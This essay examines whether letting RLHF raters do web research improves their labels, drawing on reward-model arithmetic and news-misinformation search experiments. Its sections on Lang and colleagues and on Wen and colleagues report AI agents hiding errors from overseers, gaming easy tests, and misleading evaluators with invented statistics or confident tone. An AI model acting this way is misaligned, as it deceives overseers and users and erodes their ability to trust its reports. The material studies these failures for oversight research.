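In some recent evaluations, a language model does the checking that WebGPT's raters did. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used one to make about 80,000 judgments of whether a source supported a statement, because paying people to do it would have cost too much. They found that 79% of the citations in GPT-5's deep research answers were accurate, compared with 58% for the equivalent product from Perplexity, an AI search company. These figures are for the systems as they were in August 2025. They also depend on the model's judgments, which correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.62 on a sample of 100.

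*AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents that do scientific research, also uses a language model as judge. Its instructions tell the model to list the claims in an answer and decide whether the quotations in the attached citations fully support each one. If only a source's title is available, the model should count the source as support when the title suggests it is probably relevant. This standard is generous, since a paper called "Vitamin C and the common cold" could pass as support both for the claim that vitamin C prevents colds and for the claim that it doesn't.

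*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) divides citation errors more finely. In some deep research systems, one AI agent reads web pages and writes notes, and another turns the notes into a report. A sentence in the report may lack citations because it is faithful to notes that had none, or because the second agent left out citations that were in the notes. The labeling instructions treat these as separate errors, so a developer can tell which agent to fix.

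People who vote on Search Arena choose the answer they prefer and don't have to open any links. WebGPT had the same rater check whether an answer's sources supported it and choose the better answer, but these projects separate the two jobs. If language models become reliable at checking support, human raters could spend more time judging whether a source is credible and whether a better one contradicts it. To do that well, they would often need to look beyond the evidence supplied with the answer.

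## The case for letting raters do their own research

The main argument for open-book judging is that raters who can't look things up have to go by whether a claim looks right, so training on their choices teaches a model to write answers that look right. This does little harm on easy questions, because the true answer usually looks right too. It does harm when a false answer looks better than a true one, as it may in the Euro 2024 pair.

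### How research changes the reward

Suppose 60% of unaided raters prefer the fluent Munich answer and 40% prefer the plain Berlin answer. All the shares in this example are invented. Let d be the reward for the Munich answer minus the reward for the Berlin answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average penalty over many such raters is:

L(d) = −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.6, so the penalty is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6. There, the formula gives the Munich answer a 60% chance of winning, which matches the raters' choices. Solving for d gives ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the trained reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

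Now suppose the raters may search, and the share who prefer the Munich answer falls to 25%. Some of that 25% never thought to check the city, and others found the mistake but liked the prose enough to forgive it. The gap becomes ln(0.25/0.75), or about −1.10, so the reward model scores the Berlin answer higher. If 60% of closed-book raters still preferred Munich, collecting more of their comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

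Which answer gets the higher reward matters a great deal because training exaggerates small differences. If a developer has the model write both answers and keeps the one with the higher reward, a gap of 0.41 is enough to keep the Munich answer every time, although four in ten raters rejected it. In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting too far from the original model. Training that reached its ideal end point would multiply the odds of the Munich answer against the Berlin answer by e^(d/β), where d is the reward gap. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out giving each answer equally often, the closed-book labels would make the Munich answer about 58 times as likely as the Berlin answer (1.5 to the tenth power), while the open-book labels would make the Berlin answer about 59,000 times as likely as the Munich one (3 to the tenth power). Real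 training stops well short of this end point, but it pushes in the same direction.

By the same arithmetic, research would sometimes achieve little. If it lowered the share of raters preferring the Munich answer only from 60% to 55%, the gap would shrink to 0.20 and the model would still learn the mistake. If only 45% of unaided raters had preferred Munich, the reward model would already favor Berlin, and research would just make it favor Berlin more strongly.

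### Raters who see only part of the situation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a general theory of this problem. They considered AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer while the rater sees only some of what happens. They kept the logistic formula but assumed that raters compare the value they expect, given what they saw. Leaving out a constant for how consistently raters choose, the formula becomes:

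P(o preferred to o′) = σ(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])

Here G is the true value of everything that happened during an attempt, and o and o′ are what the rater saw of two attempts. E[G | o] is the average of G over everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is after seeing o. A developer who applies ordinary RLHF to such choices gets a reward model that estimates E[G | o] instead of G. Training then favors whatever behavior looks best to the rater.

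In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install a graphics driver and a software toolkit called CUDA, and the rater reads only the log. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the CUDA installation then fails, the rater sees nothing about CUDA and has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A trusting rater assumes it never tried, which looks better than an error message, so the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious the rater must be before the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors, and in their simulations the agent's behavior changed at the point they had predicted.

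Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation. The agent's behavior looks better to raters than the best behavior would, and on average they overestimate it by more. In the opposite fault, overjustification, the agent gives raters less reason to underestimate it than the best behavior would, but gets worse results. For example, an agent with a suspicious rater may print a long log to prove that an installation worked, even though the rater would rather not read it. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

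They proved that if one policy, or way for the agent to act, looks best to the rater but a different one is truly best, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and no randomness in what the rater sees of a given attempt.

A rater who only reads the Euro 2024 answers can't observe where the match took place. Lang and colleagues point out that a model can get away with lying when the evaluator doesn't observe the relevant facts. Research lets the rater observe more, so with good sources it should bring the expected value closer to the true value. It could also reduce overjustification, since a rater who can look up the venue doesn't need four citations for it in the answer.

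A developer could instead leave raters as they are and correct for what they don't know. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior. A version that accounted for exactly what the rater believed found it in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the remaining case, which involved hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. No amount of analysis can therefore determine from the rater's choices which of the two the rater would prefer.

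Correction also requires the developer to know what raters believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes this approach further but concedes that modeling those beliefs precisely is unrealistic. *RLHS* (2025) instead proposes simulating what happens after the conversation and letting evaluators judge in hindsight. A rater might then see the user arrive in Munich to tour the wrong stadium. But the simulation would expose the mistake only if it had the right venue, so someone would still have to identify the venue correctly.

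*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on the theory, measuring evaluation error as the difference between the value an evaluator sees in an agent's work and the work's true value. The theory explains why raters' ignorance can do lasting damage, but Lang and colleagues used artificial raters in their simulations, so their results can't show how often real raters mistake a bad answer for a good one.

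### Confident answers and the people who judge them

A confident tone helps make an answer look right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer in different styles, such as authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. They excluded answers where the model refused the request.

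In answers written with no instruction about style, the workers marked factual errors in 4.3% and the researchers in 20.3%. In authoritative answers, the workers marked errors in 2.2% and the researchers in 24.6%. In cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. By the researchers' count, errors were about twice as common in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, yet the workers marked errors less than a third as often in the authoritative answers. The researchers did not treat their own labels as perfectly unbiased, and their 300 answers were spread over five styles, but the difference is large.

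Separate groups of people rated the assertiveness and overall quality of answers, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, or confident answers may seem better, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. If tone does sway raters, a model trained on their preferences could learn to sound more confident without becoming more accurate. The researchers found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF and was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality.

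*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Each task had 250 questions, and the researchers paid participants more for correct judgments.

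For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes on Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually judged programs by writing a few simple tests. After training, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were barely more correct.

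| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Share of wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

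In one of the passage experiments, people did worse than chance. Some of the trained model's arguments contained invented statistics, and others used lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong choice. When the researchers rewarded the model for actually being correct, its answers improved and it misled people far less often. Supporters of open-book judging would hope for the same result if research made raters' labels more accurate.

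However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online discussion of the critique, one unpersuaded reader reported that Wen defends the setup as realistic. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

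The case for research therefore shouldn't rest on the rise in errors after training. The criticism concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models, so it doesn't seem to affect the earlier figures. Even before RLHF, people who had the whole passage accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers. But they could consult the passage, and the programmers could run the code, so neither group was rating closed-book, although both had little time to check.

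*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, a 48% increase. On a set of tasks called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements). These results support the view that training can make answers more pleasing and less honest at once, but the experiments didn't test whether letting evaluators do research would prevent this.

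### A reward model built with open-book raters

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared reward models trained on different kinds of human judgment. Its annotators could consult search engines, general chatbots such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and specialized models for mathematics or code. The guidelines required them to use a search engine for tasks that involved checking facts. They checked code by having a language model run it.

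Annotators could not leave the labeling entirely to a language model, and they were responsible for the final judgment whatever tools they used. But to save time, the team had language models first mark many answers as correct or incorrect. Annotators still generally read the answers, but they no longer had to question a chatbot about each one. An annotator who saw an answer already marked "incorrect" may have found it hard to judge independently.

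Language models also wrote notes on each pair, which annotators could read and correct. The notes covered the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. For a question about the Euro 2024 final, a note could rank naming the right venue above writing well. If annotators couldn't decide which answer was better, the team discarded the pair.

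To see what each part contributed, the team gave the same annotators three different batches of comparisons. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding comparisons that annotators judged from only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. It reached 72.1 when annotators also had the notes, and 74.2 when they followed the full protocol, with search engines and language models. Differences between the batches probably don't explain the last gain of 2.1 points, because reward models trained on each batch beforehand differed by at most 0.6 points.

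This is fairly good evidence that the whole protocol produced more useful labels, and unlike most research on fact-checking, it comes from people judging AI answers. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of search, because annotators under the full protocol also had chatbots, code execution and stricter rules, any of which could account for much of the gain. Some of the gain could also come from agreeing with a language model, since one of the project's benchmarks takes its labels partly from GPT-4's ratings, which people then verified.

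The team also relabeled comparisons from its human-verified data and counted how often the new labels matched the old ones. On pairs with an objective answer, people without language models matched 81% of the time, and people working with language models matched 87% of the time. On subjective pairs, the figures were 76% and 77%. This fits the idea that outside help is most useful for questions of fact. But the old labels came from annotators who could use language models, so the comparison favored methods that used them.

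If research mainly helps with factual questions, its value depends on how many comparisons contain one. Language models classed 74.8% of Skywork's pairs as objective, and in a check of 500 items, people agreed with the models' objectivity labels 87.4% of the time. Requests for information made up 40.4% of the data and coding another 32.7%. Raters would have much less to look up in a dataset of poems and role-play.

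### AI judges with web search and code execution

The effect of tools is easier to test on language models that act as judges than on people, because a developer can run the same judge on the same pairs of answers with and without tools. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that could use tools. It first decided whether any of its tools suited the answers. To check facts, it broke an answer into separate claims, rewrote each claim to make sense on its own, and searched the web up to three times per claim by default. Other tools ran code or checked calculations. A language model then read the results and chose the better answer.

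To test the system on long factual answers, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 requests, then planted one to three errors in one of them. A simple judge based on GPT-4o picked the answer without planted errors 63% of the time on its own and 81% of the time with the system's tools, which included search. A judge with more elaborate instructions, which told it to write its own answer first, scored 78% without the tools and 80% with them, so better instructions alone brought most of the improvement that the tools brought to the simple judge. Three people judged the same pairs. They called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they picked a winner, they chose the answer without planted errors 77% of the time on average.

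The tools helped most with difficult programming problems. The judge with elaborate instructions chose the correct program 38% of the time without tools and 72% of the time with tools. Judges without tools did worse than chance because they tended to prefer GPT-4's incorrect programs to correct ones from another source. Running the code gave judges with tools evidence that didn't depend on how the program looked.

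Results in mathematics were mixed. On one set of hard problems, tools raised the same judge's score from 88% to 93%. On another, which the researchers had limited to problems that GPT-4o got wrong, this judge scored higher without tools than every version with tools. On simple programming tasks, where the best judges without tools were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. The researchers suspect that running the code introduced new errors.

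They also studied 30 mistakes the system made on general tasks outside its specialties. In nine of them, it used the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes fact-checked answers to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the refusal. In 18 of the 30, including some of those nine, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. More information didn't help when it had misunderstood what made an answer good.

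In a further experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o web search and code execution without the step-by-step procedure. This did not notably improve its performance on any of the four datasets. With the elaborate instructions, the tools also made the judge less reliable, because it often failed to give its verdict in a usable form.

The study provides only indirect evidence about people. A person asked to check 30 claims may get bored, check two and guess the rest, while a language model can check them all. But people can usually do simple arithmetic, don't share GPT-4o's bias toward text by similar models, and may notice more readily that a website is a joke or an advertisement. The models were also from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may need less guidance. The finding that a judge with access to a tool won't necessarily use it well probably applies to people too.

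### Finding good sources and using them

Research improves a comparison only if the rater checks the right claim, finds a good source and lets the result affect the choice. Allowing research doesn't ensure any of this. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers overlooked many factual errors even though they had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google.

The workers may have had too little time for even one careful search. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay across the project's tasks was just over £13 an hour. If that rate held for this task, they spent less than three minutes reading a request and two answers and checking both answers for seven kinds of error.

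Raters who do research also have to overcome their first impressions. As a test, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. These answers should have scored badly for relevance, but they were no more likely than others to contain false statements. Workers still marked them as factually wrong more often. They seem to have decided that the answers were bad and then assumed they had other faults too.

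Bad research can be worse than none. If enough raters find a report of Spain's semi-final in Munich and mistake it for the final, the share who prefer the Munich answer could rise from 60% to 70%, which would roughly double the reward gap, from about 0.41 to 0.85. A model can also learn to exploit weaknesses in raters' research. Wen and colleagues observed that, after training, incorrect programs could pass every test people wrote to check them. The bugs may have exaggerated this effect, but a model trained with raters who search could similarly learn to put its errors where they seldom look, such as in the details of an obscure court case.

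Supporters of open-book judging can reply that these are reasons to organize research better, not to forbid it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 trained annotators, told them when they had to search and gave them notes on what mattered in each comparison. That is a much stronger arrangement than telling crowdworkers they may use Google. But the best results from open-book judging therefore come from a selected and supervised team, and a developer who only lifts a ban on searching can't expect the same. Experiments on web search, most of them with news stories, have tested how well people do when they search on their own.

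## Does searching the web make raters more accurate?

Two research projects on news articles appear to have opposite results. In one, crowdworkers who searched the web before judging an article came closer to journalists' verdicts. In the other, people who searched were more likely to believe false articles.

### Crowdworkers compared with journalists

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021; final journal version 2023) tested three procedures on 368 articles. More than half came from a set that Facebook's software had flagged for possible fact-checking. The rest were among the most popular articles of the day on mainstream and low-quality news sites.

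The researchers recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three procedures. Every rater opened the article and scored it from 1 ("not misleading at all") to 7 ("false or extremely misleading"). The first group did no research. The second group first spent up to five minutes looking for evidence for and against the article, and pasted in the most convincing link. The third group didn't search but reviewed up to four links that the searchers had found, which were the most popular with liberals, moderates, conservatives and everyone together, minus any duplicates. For each article, the researchers collected 54 ratings under each procedure, a third from each political group.

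Four journalists did their own searches and rated how misleading the same articles were. They often disagreed, so the researchers compared panels with each journalist in turn rather than treating any one journalist's ratings as the truth. They set one journalist aside and measured the correlation between that journalist's ratings and the average ratings of a panel, made up of either crowdworkers or the remaining journalists. They repeated this for each journalist and averaged the results. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement about which articles are more misleading, and 0 means no relationship. One journalist's ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with another's, and the average of three journalists' ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the fourth's, so a panel of crowdworkers matched three journalists if it also reached 0.73.

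| Measure | No research | Own search | Links found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one crowdworker with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Crowdworkers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Crowdworkers needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Crowdworkers needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |
| Correlation of liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

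A panel of 16 raters who searched the web predicted a fourth journalist's judgment slightly better than three other journalists did, while 54 raters who did no research could not match even two journalists. The figure of 16 is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the articles, the number of searchers needed to match three journalists ranged from about 8 to 53. The advantage of searching over doing no research is much more certain, since it appeared in every resample and at every panel size.

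The search procedure also filtered out more people. All recruits had to try a sample task and pass short tests before starting, and 41% of those assigned to no research qualified, compared with 28% of those assigned to search. The searchers may therefore have been more diligent or skilled to begin with, as Resnick and colleagues acknowledge. But 39% of those assigned to review links qualified, almost as many as with no research, and those who did still agreed with journalists more than unaided raters did. Selection can't easily explain that improvement, though it could explain some of the extra advantage of panels that searched for themselves.

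The comparison may also favor searchers because the journalists used the same search form. If a journalist and a crowdworker both trusted the same mistaken page, their agreement would count as a success.

### Political agreement and shared links

Both kinds of research brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together, but the effect depended on the articles. On 109 political articles from the Facebook set, searching raised the correlation between the two groups' average ratings from 0.69 to 0.81. On the popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, the correlation stayed at 0.83.

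On the 109 political articles, a fairly small sample, searching seems to have moved liberals and conservatives toward each other without moving them much closer to the journalists. The correlation between one crowdworker and one journalist was 0.42 without research and 0.43 with it, and matching two journalists took about 15 raters either way.

Links found by others helped a single rater about as much as searching did. In larger panels, searching helped more, and with five raters it did better in 98% of the resamples. Raters who reviewed the same links agreed more with one another than searchers did, but Resnick and colleagues suggest that the links may also have led them to make the same mistakes. Searchers' individual ratings were noisier, but much of that noise canceled out when a panel's ratings were combined.

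This supports the argument that pooled judgments benefit from independence, but it weakens the case for keeping raters off the web to protect that independence. In the best panels in this experiment, everyone had used a search engine but had chosen their own search terms and pages.

### Searches that made false articles more believable

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on popular articles, again from both mainstream and low-quality sites. In four of them, people judged the articles within two or three days of publication. A panel of professional fact-checkers, usually five or six, also assessed each article. Their most common verdict ("true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine") served as the gold label.

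In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged one group, but not the other, to search for evidence before judging. Searching raised the probability that a person would rate a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to about 36%, a relative increase of 19%.

In the second experiment, the same people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their verdict to "true" after they searched. Of those who had wrongly called it true, only 5.8% changed their verdict to "false or misleading". The experiment had no control group that judged twice without being told to search, so some people may have changed their verdicts just because they reconsidered. But there is no obvious reason why reconsidering alone would make people more likely to believe the article.

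The third experiment repeated the second with new people, three to five months after publication. The fourth covered articles about COVID-19, and the fifth recorded what people found on Google. In the table below, a positive number means searching made people more likely to rate an article as true.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change for false articles, in percentage points | Change for true articles, in percentage points |
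|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recent news | separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Recent news | same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same articles, months later | same people before and after searching | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. COVID-19 news | same people before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Recent news, recorded Google searches | separate groups | +10.7 | +15.0 |

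Searching therefore often made people more willing to believe true articles too. The gain was larger for true articles from low-quality sites than for those from mainstream sites (23 points versus 9 in the fifth experiment). One likely reason is that 65% to 80% of people already rated true mainstream articles correctly without encouragement to search, so fewer people needed help.

Agreement among the fact-checkers was fairly low, at 0.42 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Searching appeared to do less harm when more of them agreed that an article was false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles that would still be labeled false if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they rechecked. Some of the harm may therefore come from borderline cases, such as an article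 that states accurate facts but leaves out important context.

### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues suspect that searchers were encountering "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little reliable information to return. Reputable outlets may never cover a fringe story, and fact-checkers may take days to reach it or ignore it. Low-quality sites copy stories from each other, so someone who looks up a false article may find several pages making the same claim and mistake them for independent confirmation.

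In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the first ten results of people's Google searches. The researchers rated the news sites with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade sites from 0 to 100 on credibility and transparency. Among people who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one result from a site that scored below 60, which NewsGuard considers unreliable, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true article.

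People who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles than people in the group that did not have to search. People whose results came only from very reliable sites were no more or less likely to believe them than that group. Reliable results seem to have prevented the increase in belief without making people better at rejecting false articles.

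These comparisons don't prove that bad results caused the belief, because people's choice of search terms affected what they saw. Someone who already leaned toward believing an article may have searched differently from a skeptic. Also, 62% of the group that had to search dropped out, compared with 20% of the other group, probably in part because its browser extension was harder to use. The people who finished had similar backgrounds in both groups, but they may have differed in ways the study didn't measure.

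### How search terms affect the results

About 9% of the searches in the fifth experiment used the false article's own headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of the difference arose because people found the original article again, but when the researchers excluded that article, the figures were still 57% and 18%. By these figures, searches that used the headline or address made up only about a quarter of all searches that returned an unreliable site.

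A single word in a search could affect whether it returned unreliable sites. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" before it. Reliable outlets were unlikely to use that phrase, so searching for it led to pages that shared the article's view.

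*Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 765 searches from the same experiment, all about false articles that people then rated true or false. People who rated the article false had searched slightly more often than those who believed it (1.8 times on average, compared with 1.5) and had found sites with higher NewsGuard scores. Their search terms also shared fewer words with the headline, and the overlap shrank as they kept searching, while people who believed the article kept using its vocabulary.

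The researchers then had a language model write search terms for the 17 false articles. Its searches returned highly rated sites, with average scores of 94 or 95 out of 100, whichever parts of the article it had read. But by then the articles were more than two years old. Elsweiler and colleagues think many false pages had disappeared or fallen in the rankings, so the simulation is weak evidence about searching for a story on the day it appears.

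Telling people how to search had little effect. In a further experiment, 200 people each used a search engine to check one of four recent false articles. Some saw a tip beside the results, such as to use their own words or to make several searches. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the sites people found. Of the people who saw no tip, 60% identified the article as false, compared with 78% of those told to read all the results before writing a search and between 51% and 57% of those who saw one of the other three tips. With about 40 people in each group, these differences could easily be chance, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

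### Teaching people to check sources

Journalists who assess an unfamiliar article tend to leave the page and look up what others have written about its author, publisher and claims, which researchers call lateral reading. Resnick and colleagues cite earlier work in which college students, and even history professors, concentrated on the page itself and judged it less well than journalists did. In another study they cite, students searched and reasoned better after two 75-minute training sessions.

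*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (July 2026) reports a trial that compared training in lateral reading with training in how to search for evidence about a claim, using a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. Both kinds of training made people slightly better at telling credible material from material that wasn't, but some of the improvements were not statistically significant. Two weeks later, every group had improved, including the one with no training, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

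There was no evidence that either kind of training backfired, even though people who received it seemed to search more. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones. These results are more encouraging than those of Aslett and colleagues, but they concern the effect of brief training rather than of searching before each judgment. They suggest that developers can't expect a short lesson to make raters skilled fact-checkers.

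### Why the two projects disagree

Resnick and colleagues pooled judgments while Aslett and colleagues studied individuals, but this explains at most part of why their results differ. Individual crowdworkers also agreed more with journalists when they searched, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.52.

But pooling raters' judgments can hide the harm that Aslett and colleagues found. Suppose searching raises each rater's chance of believing a false article from 30% to 36%, and raters err independently. A majority of five would then be wrong 25% of the time instead of 16%, but a majority of 101 would almost never be wrong in either case. Real false articles vary more in how many people believe them, and when most people believe one, a majority is more likely to be wrong than a single rater.

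Crowds may judge articles more accurately when more time has passed since publication, because fact-checks and better reporting may have appeared by then. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) describes an experiment in which crowds judged 135 articles from low-quality sites within three days of publication. Crowds of randomly chosen people agreed with the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, compared with 73% for a single fact-checker. Resnick and colleagues had crowdworkers judge many of the same articles weeks or months later, and a panel of eight matched a journalist even without research. They caution that the two teams scored crowds differently and that a gap of this size could be due to chance.

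But the third experiment by Aslett and colleagues tested the effect of time directly, and searching still increased belief in false articles months after publication. The experiment began on March 16, 2020, two days after Resnick and colleagues finished collecting their ratings. One of the two sets of articles Resnick and colleagues used came from the same five categories of news site as Aslett's and nearly the same dates, so the projects probably shared many articles. Changes in what the web contained can therefore hardly explain their different results.

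The instructions differed slightly. Resnick and colleagues told raters to look for both supporting and challenging evidence. Aslett and colleagues asked for the best evidence on either side, and told people who found no source they trusted to use the most relevant evidence from any source. That last instruction could have encouraged some people to rely on a bad page. However, another experiment with different wording produced similar results, and the effect was largest in the fifth experiment, where people had to search to receive full payment.

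The participants may matter more. Crowdworkers in the first project had passed a test on the instructions and a political knowledge quiz, and half of them rated 14 or more articles. Most participants in the other project were survey respondents who judged one to three. In the fifth experiment, people with lower digital literacy were more likely to search for the exact headline or web address. Screened and practiced raters might therefore benefit more from the same search engine, but neither team tested this directly.

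The effect of searching also depends on the claim people look up. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) asked people in Japan to investigate a false claim that ethnic Koreans living there made up more than 20% of welfare recipients. The share was about 1.7%, according to government figures. In the first of two experiments, 25.6% of people who searched for this claim believed it afterward, compared with 37.9% of a control group that searched for something else. In the second, with 2,189 people, searching also reduced belief in the claim, even among people told to look for information they agreed with.

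This claim was hateful and widespread, but it was not in a data void, because an official statistic contradicted it and most people found neutral, factual pages. The experiments show that searching can correct a mistake, but they tested only one false claim, so they don't show that it usually does.

### The effect of the scoring method

The projects also measured success differently. Aslett and colleagues focused on how many people believed false articles. Resnick and colleagues used the correlation with journalists' ratings across all articles, which depends on whether raters can tell more misleading articles from less misleading ones. If everyone became one point more trusting of every article, more people would believe the false ones, but the correlation would not change.

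*Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (2023), a companion paper by the first of these teams, found that encouraging people to search made them 7.1 points more likely to rate a true article as true and 5.9 points more likely to rate a false article as true. But it had no effect on how many correctly rated a false article as false. The additional people who believed false articles seem to have come mainly from those who would otherwise have said they couldn't tell.

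Whether searching helped in this case depends on how the developer scores verdicts. Searching increased the share of correct verdicts on true articles and left the share on false ones unchanged. In the first experiment by Aslett and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of the judgments with a clear gold label were about true articles, and with that mix the overall share of correct verdicts would rise by about five points. But searching also did harm if the developer considers confidently accepting a falsehood worse than admitting uncertainty.

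The results look more consistent for articles from low-quality sites. In all five experiments, searching raised belief in true articles from these sites more than in false ones, although the difference was sometimes as small as one or two points. This fits Resnick and colleagues' finding that searching was especially useful for 98 articles from outside the mainstream, where it cut the number of crowdworkers needed to match one journalist from 16.5 to 3.9. Searching may help people tell true from false on unfamiliar sites but also make them trust such sites more in general.

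That doesn't remove the whole conflict. In the three experiments that had people judge before and after searching, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true articles when all sites are counted. Resnick and colleagues also found that, with both kinds of research, more articles got the highest score for being misleading from most raters, which a general rise in trust wouldn't explain. The remaining difference probably comes from who searched and how well, but the evidence isn't strong enough to be sure.

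### What may carry over to AI answers

None of these experiments involved AI answers, so any lesson for raters is an inference. The most important difference is probably where the false claims come from. Publishers of false news often repeat each other's stories, which fills data voids with apparent confirmation. When a language model invents a court case or a scientific paper, there may be no web page that mentions it. A rater who searches for it is then less likely to find false support than someone checking a conspiracy theory.

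But the rater may also find nothing, which is hard to interpret because a search can return no results for a real but obscure paper as well as for an invented one. Raters who assume that anything they can't find is false will sometimes penalize accurate answers on specialized subjects. If they give the model the benefit of the doubt instead, they will reward invented claims.

True details can also make a false one nearby more believable. A rater checking the Munich answer about the Euro 2024 final might confirm that Spain won, that the score was 2–1 and that Oyarzabal scored late. After three successful checks, the rater may not bother to check the city. Searching would then have increased the rater's trust in a wrong answer, even though every page they read was accurate.

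Some of a model's errors are common misconceptions repeated from the text it learned from, and many web pages support them. A rater who copies a sentence about a health fad into a search engine may find people selling the product, much as searching for "engineered famine" led to sites that promoted the idea. The experiments on false news seem more relevant to this kind of error.

Comparing two answers should help raters who search in two ways. First, when the answers disagree, the rater can search for the disputed fact ("Euro 2024 final venue") without copying the wording of either answer. Second, if searching makes both answers seem more believable by the same amount, the rater's preference should stay the same. The label improves only if searching raises trust in the correct answer more than in the false one. When raters judge a single answer as accurate or inaccurate, no second answer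 offsets the extra trust, so the harm that Aslett and colleagues found is a greater concern.

Many factual questions people ask chatbots are also more clear-cut than whether a news article is misleading. Fact-checkers would rarely disagree about where a soccer match took place, for example. The harm from searching seemed to weaken as fact-checkers agreed more, so it may be smaller for simple facts. On political questions, developers should be more cautious about treating agreement among raters as a sign of accuracy, because searching can increase agreement between liberals and conservatives without bringing either group much closer to the experts.

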